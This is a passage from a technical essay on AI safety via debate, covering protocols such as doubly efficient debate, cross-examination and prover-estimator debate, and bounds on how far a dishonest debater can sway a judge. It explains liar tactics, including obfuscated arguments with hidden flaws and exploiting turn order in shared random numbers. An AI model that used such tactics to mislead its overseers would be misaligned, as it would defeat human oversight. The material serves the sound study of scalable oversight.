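The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rejects Alice's claim. Her error had to be somewhere, because correct values for the two halves always add up to the correct total. For all numbers of up to 100 bits, about 10³⁰ of them, the debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge does 100 additions and tests one number.

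If Alice's total is true and she is honest, every figure she gives is true, so the final check confirms her figure whichever half Bob disputes. Her total is accepted with probability 1 whether or not Bob is honest, so his influence is zero. If the total is false, an honest Bob always finds a false half, and Alice is certain to lose whatever figures she gives. She would also lose if she played honestly, because the true figures for the two halves would not add up to her claimed total, so her influence is zero too. In the terms used earlier, completeness is 1 and the soundness error is 0.

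Unlike sum-check, this protocol needs no random challenges, because an opponent who knows where the error is chooses the next claim.

The general result of Irving and colleagues covers every problem in PSPACE, because the answer to any such problem is yes exactly when a formula of the kind described earlier (∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …) is true. Alice supplies the messages marked ∃ and Bob those marked ∀. If the formula is true, Alice has an opening message that leaves a true formula beginning with ∀, which stays true whatever Bob replies. She can continue this way until the last message, when the judge evaluates the formula directly. If the formula is false, Bob can keep it false in the same way. The expected outcome stays at 1 or 0 whatever the dishonest side does, so the variance bound is zero.

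*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that O(log n) queries by the judge are enough for any problem this kind of debate can decide, where n is the length of the input.

Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy because they do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. An honest Bob must identify which half is false, which may take more computing power than he has. The halving method also works for simulating a long process step by step, but only if the process is deterministic.

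### One liar out of two debaters

Saks's limit of fewer than half dishonest players seems to rule this out, since one debater out of two may be dishonest.

The two-party argument applies unchanged to the prime-counting debate. For any given total, either Alice can force the judge to accept it or Bob can force the judge to reject it. This power ruins a coin flip because the party who has it may be dishonest. In the debate, it always belongs to the debater who defends the truth, who is Alice if the total is true and Bob if it is false.

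Which debater can win under best play depends on the truth only because the judge can check a fact. Suppose Alice argues that a hidden coin shows heads, Bob argues that it shows tails, and the judge never sees the coin. Irving and colleagues mention this as a question that nobody can usefully debate, and the backward calculation shows why. The judge's ruling depends only on the transcript and perhaps on the judge's own coin tosses, so the game tree is the same whichever way the hidden coin landed. Let v be the probability that the judge rules for heads when both debaters play as well as possible.

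- If the coin shows heads, a dishonest Bob can hold this probability down to v, so completeness is at most v.
- If the coin shows tails, a dishonest Alice can get a ruling for heads with probability v, so the soundness error is at least v.

Completeness therefore cannot exceed the soundness error under any debate rule. If a rule makes the judge believe a truthful Alice at least 60% of the time, whatever Bob does, it also lets a lying Alice win at least 60% of the time. If the judge may look at the coin, completeness is 1 and the soundness error is 0. This is an inference from the definitions of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, using backward calculation, and not a theorem from either debate paper.

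A judge who can toss coins but can't check anything can still produce a fair coin flip. In a debate about a fact, however, the judge's coin tosses can't replace checking.

### When a lie can overturn a certain verdict

A debate can be unsafe even when no theorem forces a bias. Suppose a conclusion holds only if all of 100 sub-claims are true, and exactly one is false. An honest Alice admits which one, and the judge rejects the conclusion with certainty. Under honest play, p is 0 and X never changes, so the variance bound and the tampering bounds all give zero.

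Suppose a dishonest Alice asserts that all 100 sub-claims are true when one is false. Bob cannot tell which one is false, so under the protocol he picks one at random for the judge to check. He finds the false one with probability 1/100, and Alice wins the rest of the time, so her influence is 0.99.

If Bob could recognize the false sub-claim, Alice would have no influence. As in the earlier appeal example, this difference doesn't appear in honest runs, because an honest Alice never asserts the sub-claim. Checking the cap on her message does expose it, because her lie raises X from 0 to 0.99.

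*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions a classic debate strategy that requires every sub-claim to be true, and shows that a majority rule can be just as fragile as that requirement. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her conclusion, a single wrong paper among the 50 removes her majority, and Bob has to check all 50 to be sure of finding the error.

### Honest play that is right only 70% of the time

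Human debates give little reason to expect certainty. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments from late 2019 in which an honest and a dishonest debater argued about tricky physics questions. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time. Early free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater often dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of its argument. Later versions narrowed the dispute to one specific claim, and the judge's view of that claim decided the whole debate.

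These experiments measured how well an honest side does against a dishonest one. They did not test what happens when both sides are honest, where an easily confused judge might also make mistakes.

Suppose honest play gives the right verdict 70% of the time in a debate with six rounds of one message each. The variance bound is no longer zero, because the squared jumps add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average. In at least one round, the root-mean-square jump is therefore at least √(0.21/6), or about 0.19. If honest play were right 99% of the time, this bound would be about 0.04. These calculations assume that the transcript determines the verdict. If the judge's ruling is also partly random, it counts as a seventh step, and the bound for 70% falls to about 0.17.

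The bound holds whoever causes the jump, so the liar's influence can be anywhere from 0 to 0.7. At one extreme, the judge ignores the debate and picks the right answer 70% of the time. The jump then comes entirely from the ruling, and neither debater has any influence. At the other extreme, the liar speaks last and its message settles the verdict. An honest debater in that position would produce the right verdict 70% of the time, but a liar never would.

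If the transcript determines the verdict, then by the two-party argument, either the truthful debater or the liar has a strategy that always wins. If the truthful debater has one, the prescribed honest strategy is not the best available, and a truthful debater with enough computing power could raise the success rate from 70% to 100% under the same rules. If the liar has one, better arguments cannot guarantee the right verdict, and guaranteeing it would require changing the rules or the judge's ability to check facts. The 70% success rate alone does not show which case applies.

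### Theorem by theorem

The right-hand column gives the inference for debates in which the honest strategies and the judge's rule are fixed.

| Result | Conditions that matter most | Does it apply to arguments? |
|---|---|---|
| Variance bound on jumps | Uncertain outcome under honest play | Yes, for any messages, but the jump may not be the liar's |
| Sum of caps on a party's messages | Caps hold at every position the party can reach | Yes, for any messages, and it gives an upper bound |
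| One of two parties can force a verdict | Public turns, transcript determines the verdict, unlimited computing power | Yes, but the party may be the truthful one |
| Saks's limit of one half | Both verdicts must stay possible against any dishonest half | It limits coin flips, but not debates in which the judge can check the disputed fact |
| Kahn, Kalai and Linial | One round of independent fair bits | No |
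| Bourgain and four co-authors | Independent messages of any kind, uncertain outcome | Yes for separate written reports, no for replies |
| Graham and Grimmett | Bits that tend to rise together, and a verdict that rises with them | Rarely, and it measures evidence instead of control |
| Two-party tampering bound | Verdict varies with the transcript | Yes, but it guarantees the liar nothing if debaters can concede |
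| Multi-round coalition bounds of Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Many players, short random messages | No |
| Haitner and Karidi-Heller | Many parties, uncertain outcome, corruption during the protocol | Yes for large panels whose transcript determines the verdict, but the forced verdict may be the right one |
| Bounds based on quitting early | The remaining party must still produce a fair outcome | No, if a debater who quits forfeits |

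## Debates about a computation that can be checked step by step

An honest Bob can be sure of winning the prime-counting debate only if he has enough computing power to tell which half of the range has the wrong count. Suppose both debaters know the true total but can count exactly only in small blocks and must estimate anything larger. Barnes and colleagues describe how Alice can defend a total that both debaters know is wrong. She estimates the count for each half and splits the discrepancy evenly between them, so Bob has to guess which half to dispute. Each halving also halves the amount she has to add to her estimates. By the time the debate reaches a block small enough to count, her figure for it is probably correct, in which case Bob loses.

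### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe the obfuscated argument problem, in which a dishonest debater makes a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, although both know one exists. They ran into the problem in debates between people about physics questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every question they were studying. They published examples but no success rates, so it is unclear how often the tactic would fool a judge.

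In a formal-logic version, Alice can hide a single flaw as deeply as she likes. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement P that neither debater can settle and that is as likely to be true as false. She asserts both P and P ⇒ F ("if P, then F"), which together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody knows which.

Alice can defend any claim X in the same way. She picks a new unsettled statement Q and asserts Q ⇒ X and (Q ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, both assertions are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, depending on Q. When she uses Q to defend P, and another statement R to defend P ⇒ F, her argument has four final claims, and the false one is equally likely to be any of them:

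| P | Other statement that matters | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| false | Q is true | Q ⇒ P |
| false | Q is false | (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P |
| true | R is true | R ⇒ (P ⇒ F) |
| true | R is false | (R ⇒ (P ⇒ F)) ⇒ (P ⇒ F) |

After ten levels, one of the 1,024 final claims is false. If Bob has to choose one for the judge to settle, he picks the false one with probability 1/1,024, so Alice's influence is about 0.999.

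A different rule for the judge would not help. Suppose the judge accepts an argument with probability q when Bob insists that it contains an error but cannot find it. A dishonest Bob can make the same complaint about a true claim that rests on 1,024 true statements, so completeness is at most q. A dishonest Alice wins with probability q × 1,023/1,024. Unless the judge can tell the two arguments apart in some other way, the gap between completeness and soundness error is therefore at most 1/1,024, or m/1,024 if the judge settles m claims instead of one.

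The judge can sometimes tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano imagine a dishonest debater who argues that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has no prime factors. The debater claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. An honest opponent can prove that the number is composite without knowing its factors, but cannot say which claim is false without knowing them. The judge might notice that the dishonest argument depends on a much harder problem than the honest one does. The physics arguments had no such sign. Honest arguments were also long, with about 30 claims in trees less than half complete, and a mistake in any of many claims could undermine the conclusion.

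### Writing out every step

The flaw can't stay hidden if Alice has to write out her argument as a computation that Bob is able to repeat. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a short protocol for this:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step, ending with the verdict.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong and the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge redoes that one step and accepts Alice's claim if the step is right.

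Suppose the task is to add 7, 12, 5, 9 and 3. The correct running totals are 7, 19, 24, 33 and 36. Alice claims that the sum is 46 and writes 7, 19, 34, 43 and 46. Bob does the addition himself and points to 34, the first of her totals that differs from his. The judge checks whether 19 + 5 is 34 and rejects her claim. Bob would have lost if he had pointed to 43 instead, because 34 + 9 is 43.

At the first step where Alice's record differs from the correct computation, all the earlier results that the step depends on are correct, so the step itself must be wrong. If Alice's record is correct, it passes the check whichever step Bob names. Completeness is therefore 1 and the soundness error is 0. For a computation with a million steps, each honest debater carries out a million steps and the judge checks one.

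Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient when honest debaters need only polynomial computing time and the judge needs far less. Earlier theoretical work had allowed honest debaters unlimited time, which hid the obfuscated argument problem.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could settle questions whose full arguments are exponentially long. They concluded that debaters with polynomial computing time can be trusted only on a smaller range of questions, the problems in the class MA, for which an efficient randomized checker can verify a written-out proof.

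### Two servers and a referee

*Two protocols for delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2012) considers a similar problem, in which a client with little computing power gives the same job to two or more servers. Its refereed delegation protocol guarantees the client the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. A simple way to settle a disagreement between two servers is to apply the halving method from the prime-counting debate, starting with the states they report halfway through the computation. For a million steps, about 20 comparisons narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the client can redo.

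Even nine dishonest servers out of ten cannot change the answer, because the client can check a disputed step for itself.

*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes Quin, a prototype of the method for Windows programs, and reports that it was efficient for both client and servers in tests on live cloud servers. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* uses a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, as the referee.

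A server runs an exactly defined program, but a debate may depend on human judgment, which nobody can write as a formula. Sum-check needs a polynomial, so it cannot handle such questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about what a single prover can prove are false when the computation consults a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. Two competing provers avoid this difficulty because they can narrow their dispute to one question, which the judge can put to people.

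### Cross-examination

A record of a million steps is too long for the judge to read, but if the judge reads a summary instead, a liar can later change what the summary means. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. Suppose the debater counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is right only if "between" includes 5, which the first count already covers. The debater can say that 5 is included if the opponent disputes the second count, and that it is excluded if the opponent objects to counting 5 twice.

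Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent question a separate copy of the debater that has not seen the later part of the debate. The opponent asks the copy whether "between" includes 5. The copy cannot tell which objection is coming, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. If its answers are consistent, the opponent knows which claim to attack, and if they vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

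With language models, this only requires running another copy of the model or deleting the later messages from its input. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, both debaters and the judge can question separate copies that do not communicate. The judge can also read selected parts of the record. In the protocol for written-out computations, the judge reads only the step that Bob names and the results that step depends on.

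Cross-examination alone does not cure obfuscation. A copy of Alice can't reveal the location of a flaw that Alice herself does not know.

### When people disagree about a step

Human judgment adds a complication because people may answer the same question differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle that gives the answer of a randomly chosen person, so each question has some probability of getting a yes.

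Alice must now state a probability at each step and let a random number pick the answer, instead of writing down the answer herself. Suppose a computation asks 20 questions on which people split evenly, and the verdict is 1 only if all 20 answers are yes. Honest sampling gives verdict 1 about once in a million runs. If Alice could choose the answers, she could write down 20 yeses to get verdict 1, and Bob could not fault any single yes, because half of all people would give that answer.

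In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a researcher reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which requires human judgment. Alice claims that the whole procedure gives verdict 1 with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this. If her claim is false, the probability is below 1/3. At each step t, they proceed as follows:

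1. Alice states a probability p̂ₜ that the result of the step is 1, given the earlier results. If the question is whether a certain study has a clear flaw, p̂ₜ might be 0.75.
2. A separate copy of Alice supplies a random number z_A between 0 and 1, and a separate copy of Bob supplies another, z_B. Neither copy sees the other's number.
3. The shared random number is z = z_A + z_B modulo 1, which means that they add the two and drop any whole number. If z_A is 0.62 and z_B is 0.81, the sum is 1.43 and z is 0.43.
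4. The result of the step is 1 if z ≤ p̂ₜ and 0 otherwise. Since 0.43 is less than 0.75, the result is 1 and the study counts as flawed.
5. Bob may challenge p̂ₜ, which ends the debate. The judge then puts the question to many randomly chosen people. If the share who say yes differs from p̂ₜ by at least 1/(4d), where d sets the required accuracy, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Bob never challenges, the result of the last step is the verdict. Steps that involve no human judgment have a definite result, which the judge can recompute after a challenge. The paper swaps the labels z_A and z_B between its description of the protocol and its proof, and the labels here follow the proof.

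### The coin flip inside the protocol

The shared random number makes each uncertain step a two-party coin flip that gives 1 with probability p̂ₜ instead of 1/2. Only one party has to choose its number honestly. If the numbers from 0 to 1 are arranged around a circle and Alice's number z_A is uniformly random, adding Bob's number z_B rotates every position by the same amount, so z is uniformly random too. The result is therefore 1 with probability exactly p̂ₜ, whatever number a dishonest Bob supplies. The same is true if Bob is honest and Alice is not.

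This argument fails if z_B can depend on z_A, or z_A on z_B. If Alice sees z_B first, she can choose z_A so that z is 0, which always gives the result 1, or so that z is just above p̂ₜ, which gives 0. She can do this while stating accurate probabilities, so Bob has nothing to challenge. In the example with 20 evenly split questions, she would get verdict 1 every time instead of once in a million. If Bob sees z_A first, he can defeat true claims in the same way.

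Coin-flipping theorems therefore do apply to this part of the debate. The theorem that one of two parties can always force the result assumes that they speak in turn. The separate copies remove that condition, because both sides in effect announce their numbers at the same time. A developer who ran the whole debate as a single public conversation would lose this protection, even if the rest of the protocol stayed the same.

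A trusted outside source of random numbers would also work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use one in their computer-checked version of the proof, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, so this version does not verify the coin flip between copies.

### How far small misstatements can shift the verdict

The judge allows for small errors in p̂ₜ, so a dishonest Alice can misstate it slightly at every step. If each misstatement is at most 0.001 and there are 1,000 steps, the additive bound on the total shift is 1, which rules nothing out. To get a useful bound, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the verdict is not too sensitive to small changes in people's answers.

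Let M be the computation and O the oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

|Pr[M = 1 on x with O] − Pr[M = 1 on x with O′]| ≤ K · sup_z |Pr[O(z) = 1] − Pr[O′(z) = 1]|,

where sup_z means the largest difference over all questions z. (The paper writes < instead of ≤, which cannot hold when O′ and O are the same.) If no answer probability changes by more than ε, then the probability of verdict 1 changes by at most Kε.

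Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast an average, which barely changes when a few answers do, with an exclusive OR, which a single answer can reverse. Calculating the constant for some simple rules shows how widely it varies:

| Rule for the verdict | K |
|---|---|
| Report the answer of one person picked at random from 100 | 1 |
| Majority of 101 answers | about 8 |
| Yes only if all 100 answers are yes | up to 100 |
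| Exclusive OR of 100 answers | up to 100 |

For the majority of 101 voters, K is the sum of the voters' chances of being decisive, each about 0.08 when opinion is evenly split. For the other two rules, which require all 100 answers to be yes or take their exclusive OR, K is largest when people agree completely on every question. If each answer then becomes wrong 1% of the time, a conclusion that needs every answer to be yes drops from certain to 37% likely, and the exclusive OR is wrong 43% of the time. For any computation with T steps, K is at most of order T.

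The constant K limits Alice's influence because the probabilities she states define another oracle, O′. If no question comes up twice, the debate is an honest run of M with O′ in place of O. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, so if all her misstatements are smaller than 1/d, they shift the verdict by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150, however many steps there are.

If Bob is honest, larger misstatements are unlikely to survive. He estimates each probability himself and challenges Alice's figure if it differs from his by at least 1/(2d). If she is off by 3/(4d) or more, the probability that he fails to challenge her is below 1/(50T), and the probability that the judge upholds her figure after a challenge is below 1/50. If Alice is honest, all her estimates are within 1/(8d) of the truth with probability at least 49/50. If Bob then challenges one of them, the judge upholds it with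 probability above 49/50.

For a false claim, the errors add up to

1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5,

which is the soundness error. For a true claim, the probability of acceptance is at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.63, which the theorem rounds down to 3/5.

The proof also gives tighter limits on influence than these two figures. A dishonest Alice can raise the probability of acceptance at most 1/15 above what the computation itself would give. If the computation gives verdict 1 with certainty, a dishonest Bob can reduce the probability of acceptance only to about 0.95, not to 0.6.

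### What one challenge costs

After a challenge, the judge collects r = 192d² log 100 answers. The logarithm must be natural, because the proof uses 2e^(−log 100) = 1/50 as the judge's probability of error. With base 10, log 100 would be 2, and the formula would allow an error probability of 27%.

| K | d | Tolerance 1/(4d) | Answers after a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1/600 (0.0017) | 19.9 million |
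| 10 | 1,500 | 1/6,000 (0.00017) | 1.99 billion |
| 100 | 15,000 | 1/60,000 (0.000017) | 199 billion |

In the caffeine example with K = 1, Alice wins the challenge only if between 74.83% and 75.17% of about 20 million people say that the study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the number of human judgments constant for fixed K because it doesn't grow with the length of the computation. But one could instead run the computation directly, with one human answer per question, and get the right verdict with probability above 2/3. A debate without a challenge needs no human answers, but even with K = 1, a challenged debate needs fewer than the direct computation only if the computation has more than about 20 million questions.

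The constants can be improved. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that 32d² log 100 answers are enough for the same guarantee. This is one sixth as many, but still 3.3 million for K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different constants in the computer-checked proof and advise readers to trust those constants if in doubt. That proof covers correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not the use of other computing resources.

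### Where the guarantee ends

An honest debater must be able to carry out the whole computation. Under the protocol, an honest Alice estimates each probability from 192d² log(100T) predicted human answers. With K = 1 and T = 1,000 steps, she needs about 50 million predictions for each human question. Her predictions must also match what people would really say closely enough to put her estimate within 1/1,200 of the true probability. Handling cases where people themselves are wrong is a separate problem.

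The same protocol can check a proposed solution, such as a research plan and its justification. The theorem then assumes that an honest Alice already has a good solution, and guarantees only that she can defend it. If a model reaches its answer in a way that no human could follow even with a complete record, the theorem does not apply and obfuscated arguments become possible again. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* tries to remove the need for a complete record, but requires the argument to meet a stability condition.

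The guarantee also depends on knowing K, because the designers must set d in advance. If they assume K is 1 when it is really 10, the misstatements that survive can shift the verdict by up to 10/150, or about 0.07. If K is really 100, the shift can be as large as 0.67, and the debate can't reliably separate true claims from false ones.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not limit what else a debater can convey through the transcript.

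## Debates about evidence, where no single claim should decide the outcome

Debaters can avoid carrying out every step by splitting a claim into sub-claims and pursuing only one of them, but a liar can then rely on a false sub-claim that nobody can find. Li and colleagues accept that the liar's opponent, Bob, may not be able to find it. Their protocol bans arguments in which just a few false sub-claims could change the conclusion.

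In the main example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, the probability that he finds one she is wrong about is at least 17/66, or about 26%. If she counts only 50, the fragile case described earlier, that probability can be as low as 2%.

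### Fractional block sensitivity

Let f be the rule that turns the answers to q sub-claims into a conclusion, and let z be Alice's answers. A set B of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in B would change the conclusion. If f follows the majority and Alice says yes to 66 papers and no to 33, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block, because reversing them leaves 49 yes and 50 no.

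Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, is the solution of a linear program. Give every sensitive block B a weight w_B ≥ 0, and make the total weight as large as possible without overloading any sub-claim:

ρ = max Σ w_B, where for each sub-claim i the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

Dividing the weights by ρ turns them into probabilities. A dishonest party can best hide a false conclusion by using these probabilities to choose which block of answers to falsify, so that each answer is false with probability at most 1/ρ.

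Every linear program has a dual, which in this case describes the best way to search. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, and make the total as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where for each sensitive block B the weights of the sub-claims in B add up to at least 1.

If Bob checks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, he hits each sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ. The two programs always have the same optimal value, so the best random check finds an error hidden as well as possible with probability exactly 1/ρ.

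Suppose a conclusion is true exactly when all q sub-claims are true (AND). If Alice says they are all true, each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each block a weight of 1 yields a total of q, and setting tᵢ = 1 for every i gives the same total, so ρ = q. If Alice argues that the conclusion is false, she has to mark at least one sub-claim as false. The only way to make the conclusion true is to reverse all the answers she marked as false, so ρ = 1, and Bob can check any one of them.

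When the outcome is the majority of 99 answers and Alice says yes to k ≥ 50 of them, a sensitive block must contain at least k − 49 of her yes answers. Setting tᵢ = 1/(k − 49) on each yes answer and zero elsewhere gives ρ = k/(k − 49), and spreading the w_B evenly over all blocks of k − 49 yes answers gives the same value. So ρ is 50 when k = 50, about 3.9 when k = 66 and about 2 when k = 99.

Bob's best strategy may be to check some claims more often than others. Suppose the conclusion also requires that the method shared by all the papers be sound. That sub-claim is a sensitive block on its own, so it gets a weight of 1, while the 66 papers keep 1/17 each. The weights add up to about 4.9, so Bob should check the method 20% of the time and each paper 1.2% of the time.

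Coin-flipping influence averages over random messages, while ρ depends on the worst change to the answers that Alice actually gave. If 99 people vote at random, each is decisive about 8% of the time under majority rule and almost never (2⁻⁹⁸) under AND, so AND looks very safe when measured by influence. But when Alice says that all 99 sub-claims are true, AND has a ρ of 99. The worst case also includes errors that depend on each other. The Lipschitz constant of a 101-person majority was only about 8 because independent errors tend to cancel out, but ρ can reach 51 because a liar can arrange for exactly one answer to be false every time.

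### A debate that rejects fragile arguments

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, a limit ρ and a number of levels d. The protocol of Li and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. If the agreed rule does not turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
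3. Bob solves the linear program for her answers. If their sensitivity is above the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights tᵢ, and it becomes the current claim.
5. After d levels, a human judge answers the remaining question directly. Alice wins if her answer matches.

The rule can also reject a split whose logic people cannot easily confirm, in which case Alice loses.

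If Alice's main answer is wrong, she loses each run with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever she does. To prove this, suppose that her answer to the current claim is wrong and that she passes both checks. Let B be the set of sub-claims she answered incorrectly. Reversing her answers in B gives the correct answers, and from those the rule produces the correct conclusion, which is the opposite of hers. So B is a sensitive block, and its weights tᵢ add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ. Her answer is then wrong at the next level too. Over d levels, the probability that every pick lands on a wrong answer is at least ρ⁻ᵈ, and the judge then rules against her. If she fails one of the checks along the way, she loses sooner. ∎

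Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but he doesn't need to know which of them are false, so a flaw that neither debater can locate gives Alice no further advantage. If Alice's main answer is right, she is certain to win, provided she can answer every sub-claim correctly and find a way to split the claim that stays below the limit.

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, each run has a guaranteed chance of 4⁻⁵, or 1 in 1,024, of catching a lie. Completeness is 1, but the soundness error of a single run can be as high as 0.999, meaning a liar may win 99.9% of the time. If the judge rejects the claim as soon as Alice loses any run, about 4,700 runs are enough to catch a lie with probability 99%. That is still far fewer than the 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) final questions in a full check of a tree with 99 sub-claims at each split. These figures assume that the judge answers every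 final question correctly.

The margin of Alice's majority makes an enormous difference. The table assumes five levels and the same margin at each.

| Papers Alice counts, out of 99 | Fewest she must misstate | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 in 313 million | 1.4 billion |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 1 in 4,800 | 22,000 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 1 in 880 | 4,100 |
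| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 1 in 114 | 525 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 1 in 30 | 138 |

### Prover-estimator debate

The idea of banning fragile arguments comes from an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, summarize for a general audience. Alice, the prover, splits claims into sub-claims, and she also chooses which one to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities. At each level:

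1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
3. The judge compares these new probabilities with Bob's estimate for the current claim. If they disagree in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains points, and if they disagree in the other direction she loses points.
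4. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate moves to it.

At the last level, the judge compares Bob's estimate with a human answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later levels carry more points.

Suppose a conclusion is true only if all 100 of its sub-claims are true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says the conclusion is certainly false and each sub-claim is 99% likely to be true. If Alice picks a sub-claim and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so on average she gains nothing. Under the earlier rules, where Bob had to name the false sub-claim, she would have won 99% of the time.

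But Bob can say the same thing when all 100 sub-claims are true. His estimate for the conclusion is then completely wrong, but each of his estimates for the sub-claims is off by at most 0.01, so honest Alice can collect very little. To protect her, the protocol requires stability, meaning that if each of Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρε. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows that this condition holds exactly when the fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

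This is the revised form of the condition. The original version limited the error in each conditional probability and required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank from one level to the next. Beth Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, called that requirement pretty strong because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be correct. The revised form lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level and accounts for this growth in the payoffs instead.

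An honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, as long as she knows the answers and her argument is stable. For any strategy she might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, always being right is worth 1/4,096, and always being wrong is worth at most η. The difference is real but tiny. For the theorem to guarantee that Alice is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions, both η and the distance between the trained debaters' payoffs and the best achievable ones must be below about 2.4 millionths.

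The order of the debaters matters because Bob's strategy is built to answer the one Alice has already committed to, an arrangement game theorists call a Stackelberg game. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly testing how well Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth and correcting them. This requires the true answers, so nobody can run the construction in practice. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists. That size includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 134 million for nine sub-claims and impractically large for 99. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists a polynomial-time construction as an open problem and suggests that it will need extra assumptions.

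The guarantee also covers only average payoffs over a collection of questions. Bob may be badly wrong about one question if his other estimates make up for it, so the theorem does not bound a liar's influence on a particular verdict.

The 2026 protocol covers the same stable arguments but fixes both weaknesses. Its bound of ρ⁻ᵈ holds for every individual question, and Bob's strategy does not depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues also expect training to be more stable, because each debater's best strategy is the same whatever the other does. Both protocols still reward honesty only very weakly in any one debate when ρᵈ is large.

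Neither protocol helps an honest Alice whose true argument is fragile. Barnes pointed out that obfuscated arguments had always been a problem of completeness, since a judge who ignores every suspicious argument is never fooled by one. Barnes would prefer a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument if the debaters understand it well enough to spot a false step at once. For example, a mathematician may be able to quickly recognize a false lemma among a hundred true ones, but the sensitivity limit rejects the proof even if every lemma is true.

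### Why about ρᵈ checks are necessary

Li and colleagues prove that no cleverer protocol of this kind can do much better. Take a tree of sub-claims with d levels in which each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ at the correct answers, and suppose the final questions are all different. Then a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − β, whatever the human answers are, must ask at least

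m ≥ (1 − 2β)ρᵈ

final questions. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and β = 1%, that is 1,004 questions, and the protocol's 4,700 runs use less than five times as many.

The proof uses the hiding half of the linear program. Sensitivities multiply from level to level, so the whole tree has a sensitivity of at least ρᵈ. A set of final answers can therefore be chosen at random so that reversing all of them changes the main conclusion, yet each answer is in the set with probability at most ρ⁻ᵈ. Averaged over the choice of set, a checker that asks m questions has a probability of at most m/ρᵈ of asking about any answer in it, so this bound must hold for at least one particular set. If the checker asks about none of the answers in that set, it receives the same answers whether the conclusion is true or false and must give the same verdict. Its probability of accepting can therefore differ between the two cases by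 at most m/ρᵈ, while a reliable checker needs a difference of at least 1 − 2β.

This limit applies even if the checker sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help and can talk to Alice at length. It also means that rearranging a fragile argument doesn't help. A proof with 128 essential steps has ρ = 128 if Alice presents all the steps at once. If she pairs them up over seven levels, ρ is only 2 at each split, but the product across the levels is still 2⁷ = 128.

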